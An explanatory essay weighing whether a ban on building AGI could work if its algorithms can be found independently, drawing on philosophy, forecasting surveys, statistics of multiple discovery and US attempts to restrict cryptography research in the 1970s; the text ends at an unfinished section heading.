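# Can anyone prevent artificial general intelligence from being built if its algorithms can be discovered independently?

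## What is the argument that AGI cannot be prevented?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as most people. Several large companies are trying to build one. Some researchers want governments to forbid it, but critics often reply that a ban would be pointless because the methods are ideas, ideas spread, and if one group chooses not to discover them, another will. This argument is older than any AI system now in use. It combines several claims, and the evidence supports some much better than others.

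Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. To set the weights, developers choose an architecture (the pattern in which the numbers combine), feed in data such as text or images, and run a training procedure that changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. "Algorithm" here means this whole method, including the architecture, the training procedure and the handling of data. Compute is the processing power that carries the method out, which in practice comes from specialised chips in data centres. A group that obtains finished weights can run the system without training anything, but a group that knows only the algorithm still has to find the data and compute to train the system. Much of the dispute about prevention is about how large an obstacle that is.

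### What counts as AGI

There is no generally accepted definition of AGI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes two from companies that are trying to build it. OpenAI defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Google defines it as AI that "aims to mimic the cognitive abilities of the human brain". A program that can reason across roughly as many subjects as a person, but needs a supervisor at every step, might meet Google's definition and would not meet OpenAI's.

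Under the more permissive definitions, AGI may already exist, which would make it too late to prevent. In 2026 *Nature* published a Comment article by four academics at the University of California San Diego, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind products such as ChatGPT, are already AGI. Erika Johnson, in the university's account of the article, describes an argument in two steps. The four first argue that general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, which no individual person has, nor a human-like mechanism or abilities beyond the human range. They then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The middle tier is gold-medal olympiad results, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and competent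 creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They hold that the best language models pass the lower two tiers, and Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post in reply, objects that the article shifts from "general intelligence" to "AGI". AGI has acquired a commercial meaning, a system that can do most economically valuable work on its own, and an olympiad medal does not show that a system can do this. One can also object that matching human outputs may be weaker evidence of intelligence than it looks. Engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting text, whereas the concept of intelligence comes from human minds, whose workings nobody fully understands.

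This dispute is largely about which threshold counts as AGI. If Chen and his colleagues are right, it is too late to prevent AGI, and the remaining question is whether superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, can be prevented. Most proposed bans target superintelligence anyway. The threshold may also matter less than it seems. The experts whose views the Federation of American Scientists (2026) summarised contested the concept of AGI but broadly agreed that the risks grow as systems gain reasoning ability and autonomy, rather than appearing at a single milestone.

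### Five premises

The argument that nobody can prevent AI from reaching AGI has the same structure wherever one draws the line for AGI. The full argument needs five premises.

Premise 1: AGI is physically possible, and some algorithm yields it.

Premise 2: Someone will always want to build it.

Premise 3: Separate groups can find the algorithm, so that suppressing one discovery leaves the others untouched.

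Premise 4: Knowing the algorithm is enough to build the system.

Premise 5: No restriction can hold everywhere for good.

Conclusion: Someone will eventually build AGI, whatever anyone else does to stop it.

Some of these premises are more secure than others. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) denies premise 1, arguing that AGI is impossible and that neither the computability of physical systems nor rising benchmark scores show otherwise. If that is correct, the argument fails, but a ban is also unnecessary. Premise 2 seems secure while AGI promises money or power, but "always" makes it a strong claim, because it must hold even if most people who could build AGI come to fear it.

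Speakers often conflate premises 3 and 4. Leach, who analysed six US Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, quotes William Dally, chief scientist of the chip designer NVIDIA, telling senators that "AI algorithms are widely published and available to all" and that software can reach anywhere in the world at the press of a button. This was a largely fair description of the algorithms of the day. It does not follow that an algorithm for AGI would be equally public, still less that anyone who read it could build the system, since the chips NVIDIA sells, unlike software, must be physically shipped.

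Premise 5 depends on premise 4 more than its defenders tend to admit. Independent discovery (premise 3) establishes only that many groups would learn how to build AGI. If that knowledge were enough to build it, a restriction would have to control what people everywhere learn and think about, which plausibly no government could do. But if AGI also requires a large amount of scarce hardware, governments could restrict the hardware instead, which is a more ordinary task for them.

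### Vinge's answer and Bostrom's condition

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the argument its best-known form at a NASA symposium. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether humanity could avoid the singularity, by which he meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence starts to drive progress. He answered that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will".

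Vinge took seriously the possibility that the singularity could not happen. He mentioned Roger Penrose's and John Searle's arguments against machine minds, and a 1992 workshop whose participants disagreed about how much raw hardware power a brain contains. Most of them thought computers would match the brain in ten to forty years, but a minority conjectured that the computers of the day might fall short by as much as a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress might level off too soon and the singularity might never come. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

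He had no such doubts about politics. He argued that work would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat, because each advance in automation brings so large an economic, military or even artistic advantage that forbidding it "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thus inferred premise 5 from premise 2, reasoning that the desire to compete is so strong that no restriction survives it.

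Vinge's reasoning about competition applies better to the earlier steps in automation than to the last one, building a superhuman machine. A modest advance in automation does reward whoever has it. But Vinge also argued, in the same section, that nobody could reliably confine a superhuman machine, and a machine its owner cannot control may not help much against rivals. Governments that believed both claims would share a reason to stop before building one. Much of Vinge's argument still holds, though, because they might be unable to tell which profitable step was the last safe one.

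Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, distinguish Vinge's position, that such mechanisms make the transformation certain, from the weaker position that it is only likely. They place the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the weaker camp. Bostrom (2009) conjectured in *The Future of Humanity* that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", humanity will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". He called this the technological completion conjecture.

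The reasoning is that research priorities affect when and in what order discoveries are made more than which ones are eventually made. Even a neglected field benefits from better instruments and theory developed elsewhere. Eventually, either someone reaches the same capability by an indirect route, or the direct route becomes so easy that very little effort is enough. This is a more interesting reason for pessimism about bans than Vinge's because it doesn't depend on a race, only on the rest of science continuing and someone eventually making that small effort.

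Bostrom explicitly said that the conjecture could be false. A capability might be consistent with physics but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Or people might never develop a technology that they could, even if research in general continues. One can also accept the conjecture but deny that its condition will be met, because one believes development will effectively cease at some point.

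How a lasting ban on AGI bears on the conjecture depends on what "development efforts" means in its condition. If it means work on the technology in question, a lasting ban means those efforts have ceased, and the conjecture does not apply. If it means science and technology as a whole, which is how Bostrom's own explanation reads, a lasting ban on AGI alone would still meet the condition and would be a counterexample, because people could have developed the technology and never did. On either reading, the conjecture cannot be used to prove that a ban must fail, because whether a ban can last has to be settled first. Whether civilization will collapse or humanity will go extinct also has to be settled first. Bostrom discusses both among humanity's possible futures, and either would end development without anyone choosing to end it.

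He added that obtaining a capability does not mean using it in any particular way, or at all. Humanity could, in principle, know how to build AGI and have every component, yet still not build it.

### Ever or this century, someone or everyone

"AGI is inevitable" can mean that someone will build it one day, that someone will build it this century, or that every capable country and company will end up with it. The first two claims differ partly because a small yearly risk adds up over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a worldwide restriction has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any given year, independently of other years. It would have about a 48 per cent chance of lasting from 2026 to 2100 (0.99 to the power of 74), and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting five centuries. So someone could consistently believe that a ban has a fair chance of lasting this century but will eventually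 fail.

Even the claim about "ever" depends on the risk staying roughly constant. If the yearly risk started at 1 per cent and halved every 25 years, as monitoring improved or compliance became habitual, the ban would have about a 60 per cent chance of never failing. If cheaper hardware and better methods raised the risk instead, the ban would fail sooner. Premise 5 is therefore a claim about how the risk will change over a very long period, and nobody has observed such a trend.

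Slower progress in general would also change when AGI is expected. Fisher and Severini cite economic research from 2020 suggesting that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, as each new idea takes more effort than the last. That would delay AGI, possibly beyond 2100, but the claim that someone will eventually build it would still hold unless progress stopped altogether.

The inevitability argument requires only that someone, somewhere, succeeds in building AGI. The claim that everyone will have it requires cheap hardware, or leaked or published weights, so a restriction that failed to stop the first system might still limit the number of owners. The distinction also helps answer Leach's complaint about the Senate hearings, where industry witnesses called AI inevitable while warning that strict rules would stifle it. Leach finds the two claims contradictory, but AI could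 be unstoppable worldwide and still easy to drive out of one country. A witness who means this, however, has conceded that law affects who builds the technology, and perhaps when.

People can also easily mistake a prediction that nobody will stop AGI for proof that nobody could. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearings, said of calls for a pause in AI development, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared the situation to a gold rush. His forecast may well be correct, but it is about what legislators are willing to do. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) finds a related move in an essay by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who begins the story of AI with people learning to melt sand and make chips from it. Starting so far back makes a series of choices look like a natural process. Fisher and Severini add that believing AGI is inevitable can help bring it about, since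 a developer who is sure that somebody will build it has a reason to build it first. None of this shows that the argument is wrong, but it does make the confidence of people racing to build AGI poor evidence for it.

### Relinquishment

The fullest early exchange on whether to give up such technologies took place in 2000. In his Wired essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, looked at genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms) and robotics. He concluded that the only realistic course was relinquishment, which meant holding back the most dangerous technologies by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

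Joy accepted much of what his opponents believed about ideas. Unlike uranium or plutonium, he wrote, ideas need no mining or refining, and people can copy them freely. He concluded that the time to act is before discovery. As a precedent, he cited biological weapons, which the United States gave up unilaterally, reasoning that they would take enormous effort to create but little effort for others to duplicate. He expected verification to be difficult but not impossible, depending on how hard it is to tell forbidden work from legitimate work. Nuclear technology divided fairly well into civil and military uses, and instruments could detect a test. The newer technologies had commercial uses throughout, so inspectors would need access to private companies and computer networks on an unprecedented scale.

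The inventor Ray Kurzweil shared Joy's view of the dangers but rejected his remedy. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) argued that nanotechnology results from a trend towards smaller devices across all technology, and that many separate projects with different aims are advancing it, so there is no single effort to halt. He wrote that giving up technological progress would be economic suicide for a company or country competing with others. Abandoning a broad field would also, he argued, drive it underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise.

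Kurzweil did not reject relinquishment altogether. He endorsed what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a proposed guideline that nanotechnologists not build physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. The disagreement was about how much to give up. How it applies to AGI depends on whether developers could leave AGI out while continuing with the rest of AI. If they could, forbidding it would be the kind of narrow rule Kurzweil allowed. But if the ordinary improvement of useful software leads to AGI, forbidding it means halting a broad field, and his objections apply in full.

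Elsewhere Kurzweil qualified the claim that broad relinquishment cannot work. In the Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit*, he says it is not feasible, "at least not without adopting a totalitarian system", and he told the US Congress much the same in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*. This changes the argument considerably, because it allows that a sufficiently intrusive state, or group of states, could prevent AGI, and objects to the totalitarianism that would require. Someone who thought AGI dangerous enough might accept totalitarian rule to prevent it, and someone who doubted that controlling AI requires totalitarian methods would want a detailed account of what it does require.

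### What forecasters expect

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives one measure of how widely informed people accept the conclusion. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts, along with superforecasters (people with strong records of accurate prediction), how likely it was that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median answer in both groups was 80 per cent. If it does happen, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' 80 per cent by the 50 per cent chance implied by their median year gives a rough estimate of 40 per cent by 2050.

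The definition required a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it could cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. The system also had to be commercially available, so one in a secret government laboratory or one that the law kept off the market would not count. A footnote on the same page gives a different definition, the first year in which a commercial system beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, so it is less certain exactly what respondents had in mind.

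Fisher and Severini point out that in earlier surveys of this kind, people who agreed to predict a date for AGI tended to be those who already took the idea seriously. The superforecasters' answers reduce that concern here, because superforecasters are chosen for their record of prediction rather than for working on AI. The larger limitation is that each respondent's forecast already includes a guess about what governments will do. Someone could answer 80 per cent because they think no ban could ever work, or because they think a ban would work but no government will enact one. The remaining 20 per cent also combines different possibilities, including physical impossibility, a successful prohibition, a system too expensive to qualify, and a panel that cannot agree on whether a system counts as AGI.

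## Is there an algorithm to find, and would separate groups find it?

The usual argument that AGI is possible starts from the human brain, a physical object that produces general intelligence. If a computer can reproduce the behaviour of any physical system to any desired precision, then some program can do what the brain does, and that program would be an algorithm for AGI. Bishop (2020), a critic of this reasoning, describes how it encouraged both detailed simulations of brains and artificial neural networks, which imitate the brain only loosely.

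The brain also shows that such a design can arise without a designer, since evolution produced it by trial and error. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years and an enormous number of animals, so the example doesn't indicate how long engineers would need.

The most disputed step is the claim about computers, known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reject it in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model we can generate will capture, and that intelligence has to work in "non-ergodic" environments, where past observations are not a reliable statistical guide to the future. But people also live in such environments and manage without a complete model of them. A machine might manage with equally partial models, unless the brain does something that no computer can even approximate,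 which would need separate evidence.

### Could anyone learn it from data?

An algorithm may exist but be infeasible to find. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant that cognition is a form of computation, and therefore that some program would behave as people do, but they claim to prove that nobody could feasibly obtain one by machine learning.

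Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and free use of every learning method, present or future. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people might behave in them. Her task is to find a program of limited length that does better than random guessing. If B is the set of all behaviours and B_s the set that would be human-like in situation s, the program A must satisfy

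Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The fraction on the right is the success rate of a random guess. The margin ε(n) can shrink as n, the length of a situation's description, grows, but it must stay above 1/n^d for some fixed number d. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to succeed with a probability that meets the same kind of minimum.

The proof then links her task to a known hard problem, "Perfect-vs-Chance". Someone receives samples of bit strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and is promised that either a short, efficient program predicts every label or no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. The problem is to decide which is true. A fast solution to Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve this problem, because one could give her the samples and check whether she returned a program that beats chance. But Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a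 large class of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The argument is that Dr. Ingenia therefore has no fast method either.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest restate this as the claim that the sun will die before machine learning yields AGI.

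*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. Van Rooij and her colleagues define D as the distribution of human behaviour when they describe the task, but their proof that the task is hard allows D to be any distribution from which a program can draw samples quickly. A learner could succeed on human behaviour and fail on some of these other distributions. Human behaviour is highly structured. In chess, for example, the rules exclude most conceivable moves before any learning begins.

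Guerzhoy illustrates the error with image recognition. If "human behaviour" in the proof is replaced with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a standard collection, the mathematics stays the same. The proof would then show that computers cannot feasibly learn to label those photographs, although they already have. It would also show that they cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones. The theorem establishes only that every learning method fails on some distribution, which computer scientists already knew.

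Guerzhoy considers how one might repair the proof. People can follow procedures, and some procedures, such as the scrambling functions used in cryptography, are extremely hard to learn from their inputs and outputs alone. Perhaps human behaviour contains enough of these procedures to be unlearnable as a whole. But people have small working memories and do long calculations on paper, so learning may be much easier if the data include the intermediate steps. A repaired proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Convolutional networks, for example, learn natural images well because their structure suits such images. Nobody has shown that a suitable bias for general intelligence cannot exist.

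The theorem's low bar is another problem for its interpretation, because current language models choose plausible human replies far more often than random guessing would, across a very wide range of written situations. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that such performance cannot scale to the full complexity of human situations, but that is a prediction about human data, which the proof does not cover. If AGI means doing most cognitive tasks well, it also may not require human-like behaviour.

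Guerzhoy says that none of this proves AGI is possible. But the argument from the brain remains unrefuted, so it is reasonable to presume that there is an algorithm to find.

### The lists of multiple discoveries

Premise 3 of the inevitability argument is that if one group does not find the algorithm, others will. Its historical support is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently discover the same thing. Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz both developed calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection. According to *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office with his telephone a few hours before Elisha Gray.

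Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 such cases in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*. According to Kelly (2010), the two sociologists searched biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. They found five people who claimed to have invented the steamboat and at least six who claimed the electric railway. They asked whether the electric railway was inevitable once railways and electric motors existed. They concluded that an invention becomes inevitable when its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any particular inventor.

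The sociologist Robert Merton went further, arguing that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need explaining. He based this partly on the fact that scientists often abandon a project when someone else publishes first, which keeps many second discoveries out of the record. *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* describes discoveries as "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators are working on the problem. A ban on AGI research would aim to reduce the number of investigators. Merton's claim is therefore a weaker objection to bans than it first appears, because it predicts little about a problem that most people have stopped working on.

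Critics object that the lists count loosely similar discoveries as the same one. The five steamboat inventors, for example, built different boats. This objection is serious if the question is whether scientists repeat each other's ideas, but it matters much less for prevention, because a government that wanted no steamboats would have had to stop every design. Likewise, if several different algorithms lead to AGI, a ban has to stop all of them.

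The discoverers were also often in contact, or had at least read the same publications, so their work was not fully independent. Kevin Kelly, in *Progression of the Inevitable*, responds with evidence from the ancient world, where continents with little or no communication developed technologies in a similar order. But regions could follow a similar order and still develop the same technology thousands of years apart.

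A more basic problem is that the lists are selective. The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that they show people can arrive at the same idea separately, but not how often they do. Estimating that requires counting the discoveries that only one person made.

### How often it happens

Several researchers have tried to count how often separate groups make the same discovery, and Clancy brings their results together. In 1966 Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in mathematics and the sciences, and 63 per cent said that someone had published their results before them at least once in their careers. The rate per project was much lower, because a career contains many projects. Only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If respondents were halfway through on average, the chance for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent.

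Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found a similar figure in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Researchers usually deposit a finished model in a shared database before they publish it, and the database keeps it confidential until then. Hill and Stein could therefore see when two teams had worked on the same or closely related proteins without having read each other's results. This happened for 2.9 per cent of proteins between 1999 and 2017.

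The rate is much lower among American patents. Until 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first inventor instead of the first applicant, so when two applications claimed the same invention, the patent office held proceedings to decide who invented it first. It decided 1,329 of these cases from 1998 to 2014, equal to about 0.02 per cent of the roughly 6.3 million successful applications.

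These are rates of simultaneous discovery, but whether a ban works depends on whether someone else would make the discovery later. Clancy estimates this by assuming that an abandoned idea has a 2 to 3 per cent chance each year of being published by someone else. The chance that nobody publishes it within 20 years is then between 54 and 67 per cent. If the 2 to 3 per cent applies to each two-year project instead of each year, the chance rises to between 74 and 82 per cent. On these figures, an ordinary abandoned idea would more likely than not remain unpublished for two decades.

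Wars partly test whether separate groups make the same discoveries, because they cut scientists off from each other's work. After the First World War began, the share of citations to papers from the other side fell by 85 per cent, and the titles of the two sides' papers grew less similar each year until the war ended. The Cold War separated scientists for longer. Clancy quotes the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis, who had spent 20 years stuck on a problem that nobody he asked in America could solve. When contact resumed, he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a great deal of work on problems of that kind. American mathematicians, a large and very capable community, had failed for decades to reproduce their rivals' results.

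Overall, Clancy concludes that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be important and uncommon for the rest. Every large AI company knows that AGI would be very valuable, whereas American mathematicians had no particular reason to race towards results they had never heard of. The low rates for typical papers and patents therefore probably understate the chance that a second group would find the algorithms for AGI. Those rates may still apply to some of the smaller ideas along the way, whose importance nobody recognises until afterwards.

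### What chance alone predicts

The psychologist Dean Simonton explained multiple discovery without assuming that any discovery is inevitable. In his model, many people search, each has a small chance of success, and their successes are independent. The number who make a given discovery in a given period then follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events. If μ people make the discovery on average, the probability that exactly k people make it is e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, and the probability that no one does is e^(−μ).

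If μ is 1, nobody makes the discovery during the period in 37 per cent of cases, exactly one person does in another 37 per cent, and two or more do in 26 per cent. About 42 per cent of the discoveries that someone makes are therefore multiples. A historian who looked only at these discoveries would see many multiples and might conclude that science was bound to find whatever there was to find, although more than a third of the possible discoveries had gone unmade. The long lists of multiples are thus compatible with luck playing a large part in what gets discovered.

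In this model, if a ban stops 90 per cent of the searchers and the rest are of average ability, μ falls to a tenth of its former value.

| Average number of discoveries in the period, with everyone searching | Chance of at least one | Chance after 90% of searchers stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.3% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 39% |
| 1 | 63% | 9.5% |

If μ is 5, discovery is almost certain without a ban and less likely than not under a ban that stops nine searchers in ten. So one can believe both that AGI is nearly certain on the present course and that a ban with many violators would probably prevent it during the period. If μ is 50, the same ban achieves almost nothing. Nobody knows μ for AGI. Clancy's estimate for an ordinary abandoned idea, 2.5 per cent a year, gives a μ of 0.5 over 20 years.

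If the remaining tenth of the searchers continue for ten periods, the average number of discoveries returns to its original value, and the chance of discovery rises from 39 per cent back to 99.3 per cent. In this model, a partial ban delays the discovery but prevents it for good only if the search eventually stops or keeps shrinking.

The model does not account for how ideas build on earlier ones. Suppose AGI requires three successive discoveries, each made an average of 5 times in its own period when everyone is searching. The chance of completing all three on schedule is then about 98 per cent. With 90 per cent of searchers gone, each discovery has a 39 per cent chance of being made on schedule, and the chance of completing all three falls to about 6 per cent. A missed step can still be made later, so these figures again measure delay, but a long chain makes a partial ban more effective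 than the single-discovery figures suggest. However, better tools and theories from permitted research can make each remaining step easier, which is the mechanism behind Bostrom's technological completion conjecture.

Real searchers also depend on one another. If a ban closes journals and conferences as well as laboratories, those who continue can no longer draw on other people's results, and μ may fall by more than 90 per cent. But a ban would not remove people at random. The tenth who carry on might work for a well-funded state and be far more productive than average, in which case μ could fall by less than 90 per cent.

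### Two rediscovered secrets

Cryptography offers unusually good tests of premise 3, because intelligence agencies keep their discoveries secret for years and sometimes release dated papers. The best-known case comes from Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ), the British signals intelligence agency.

In the 1960s the armed forces had to distribute huge numbers of secret keys, because everyone assumed that two people could not communicate securely unless they already shared a secret. James Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, describes how a 1944 report from Bell Telephone changed his mind. It proposed that the person receiving a telephone call add noise to the line to mask the caller's voice, then subtract the noise, which only the receiver knew. Ellis saw that secure communication without a shared secret might be possible if the recipient took part in the encryption.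 In January 1970 he wrote an internal report proving that this was possible in principle, using lookup tables far too large to build.

A new recruit, Clifford Cocks, found a practical method in November 1973. The recipient chooses two large prime numbers, P and Q, and sends out only their product, N. The sender raises the message to the power N and transmits the remainder after dividing by N. Anyone who knows P and Q can recover the message, but an eavesdropper would have to factor N, which is extremely hard when the primes are large. Malcolm Williamson described a different method in January 1974 and later found a simpler one, in which each party combines their own secret number with a number received from the other, and both arrive at the same key.

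Researchers outside the agency later rediscovered all of this. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in June 1976, more than six years after Ellis's report; Ralph Merkle had also found it. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a practical method, now known as RSA, in April 1977, about three years and five months after Cocks. Diffie and Hellman published their method for agreeing on a key in November 1976. Williamson had thought of the same method some time earlier but did not write it up until August 1976.

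According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*, Diffie and Hellman did not know of the British work, which GCHQ disclosed only in 1997. The evidence that GCHQ was first comes from papers the agency itself released, but Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* reports that experts believe the claim, and the Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted it too. Ellis shows that Cocks's method is a special case of RSA, and that Williamson's second method is identical to Diffie and Hellman's except for one restriction on a number.

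The open researchers also moved faster once they had the idea. GCHQ took almost four years to get from Ellis's proof to Cocks's method, while RSA appeared ten months after Diffie and Hellman's first paper. Publication may have sped up the work by bringing more people into the search, though a single comparison could easily be luck.

The second secret lasted much longer. In the early 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the American national standard in 1977, as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). IBM's designers knew of a powerful way to attack such ciphers, later called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and follows how the difference changes as the cipher scrambles them. In DES, the secret key affects both messages equally at the start of each round, so it cancels out of the difference. Some differences then lead to certain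 results far more often than to others, and these patterns eventually reveal the key.

Don Coppersmith, a member of the design team, writes in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that the team knew the technique by 1974 and chose the cipher's lookup tables to resist it. After discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency, IBM kept its reasons for the design secret because explaining them would have revealed an attack that worked on many other ciphers.

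Some of the ideas behind differential cryptanalysis became public in 1988, when Bert den Boer broke a Japanese cipher. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir began investigating the technique the same year, and in 1989 Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES without explaining how it worked. Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, about 16 years after IBM's team had designed a cipher to withstand it, and papers by Biham and Shamir soon followed. Their later book, *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, presents it as a new type of attack.

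So secrecy delayed public knowledge of the main ideas of public-key cryptography by three to six years, and of differential cryptanalysis by about 16. The difference may be partly due to how many outsiders were looking. Civilian cryptography was a small field in 1974 but had grown considerably by the late 1980s. The government had also published the full DES algorithm, so outsiders could study it, and Coppersmith notes that some of them worked out several of the design rules from it.

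These cases are famous because outsiders rediscovered the methods and the original holders later admitted having them, so we cannot use them to estimate how often secrets survive. If an agency still has a technique that nobody else has found, we would not know about it. Even closely guarded work can be rediscovered, as the hydrogen bomb also showed, but the share of secrets that escape rediscovery is unknown. GCHQ and IBM gained their delays only by keeping their own results quiet, and did not reduce the number of outsiders searching for the same methods.

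## What happened when the United States tried to restrict cryptographic algorithms?

GCHQ and IBM delayed the spread of their discoveries by keeping quiet about them. That was no longer enough after Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key cryptography in 1976, because the people making the discoveries did not work for a government. The United States therefore tried to control what outsiders did with cryptographic algorithms. Until about 1982 it mainly targeted what researchers published, and it failed. From then until 2000 it concentrated on what companies exported, and had much more success. The two attempts test premises 3 and 4 of the inevitability argument separately, because people all over the world learned the algorithms but for years comparatively few used them.

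### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 a man named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes journals and organises conferences. He warned that its articles on encryption fell under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules for licensing weapons exports, and that the IEEE and the articles' authors might face prosecution. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), Meyer did not name Hellman, but he listed the journal issues containing Hellman's articles. He ended by warning that "these modern weapons technologies, uncontrollably disseminated, could have more than academic effect".

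Meyer gave only his home address, but two journalists at *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, who became NSA director that summer, denied that the agency was trying to suppress academic research. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) notes that Inman could cite a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had written on his own initiative.

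Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present papers at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University on 10 October. Hellman had already tried to avoid a conflict by asking the NSA which areas of cryptography he should stay out of, but its staff would not tell him. Restricting research that a government also does in secret is generally difficult in this way, because a list of forbidden topics would show researchers where to look.

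Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, concluded that publication was legal. Neither the executive order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act seemed to cover unclassified work on cryptography. A prosecutor might argue that giving a talk amounted to exporting arms, but a court might reject that argument under the First Amendment's protection of speech. Schwartz still advised the students, Merkle and Pohlig, not to speak, because the university could more easily justify paying an employee's legal bills than a student's, and a tenured professor could better withstand a long court case. Merkle and Pohlig at first wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to stand on the stage while Hellman presented their work. The government took no action.

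By then there was little left to suppress, because *Scientific American* had described the RSA method in August. Its inventors had also offered a technical report to anyone who sent them a stamped envelope, and the offer drew 7,000 requests.

### Secrecy orders and research grants

Patent law gave officials a clearer power. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the Patent Office forbid an applicant to disclose an invention. In October 1977 a foundation affiliated with the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later Davida learned that he could face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he revealed the device's principles to anyone but federal agents. The Patent Office did not explain its decision, say how long the order would last or tell him whether he could appeal.

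Carl Nicolai and other engineers in Seattle received a similar order for an inexpensive voice scrambler that they planned to sell. Both cases caused an outcry in the press. The government withdrew the order against Davida in June 1978 and the one against the Seattle group in October. The power to issue these orders also applied only to people who sought patents, so it didn't cover researchers who published without applying for one.

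The government could also intervene earlier, through research funding. In 1975 a National Science Foundation (NSF) grantee asked whether only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The foundation's lawyers found no basis for this idea. From 1977 the NSF sent cryptography proposals to the NSA for comment, but would not accept objections that came without reasons.

The NSA's reviewers also had to recognise a dangerous project before anyone had carried it out. They approved the grant that Ronald Rivest used to develop RSA. His proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat", according to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs. Reviewers enforcing a ban on AGI research would probably face this problem often, because a proposal to make neural networks learn more efficiently may not reveal how far the improvement will go.

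In 1980 the NSA objected to funding proposals by Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman, and suggested they contact it about funding instead. Adleman feared that his work would be classified. The NSF funded both men. Adleman's award required him to report any results that might need classification and to delay publishing them for up to 60 days while officials decided. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to this wording and negotiated a change.

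### The failed bill and the voluntary review

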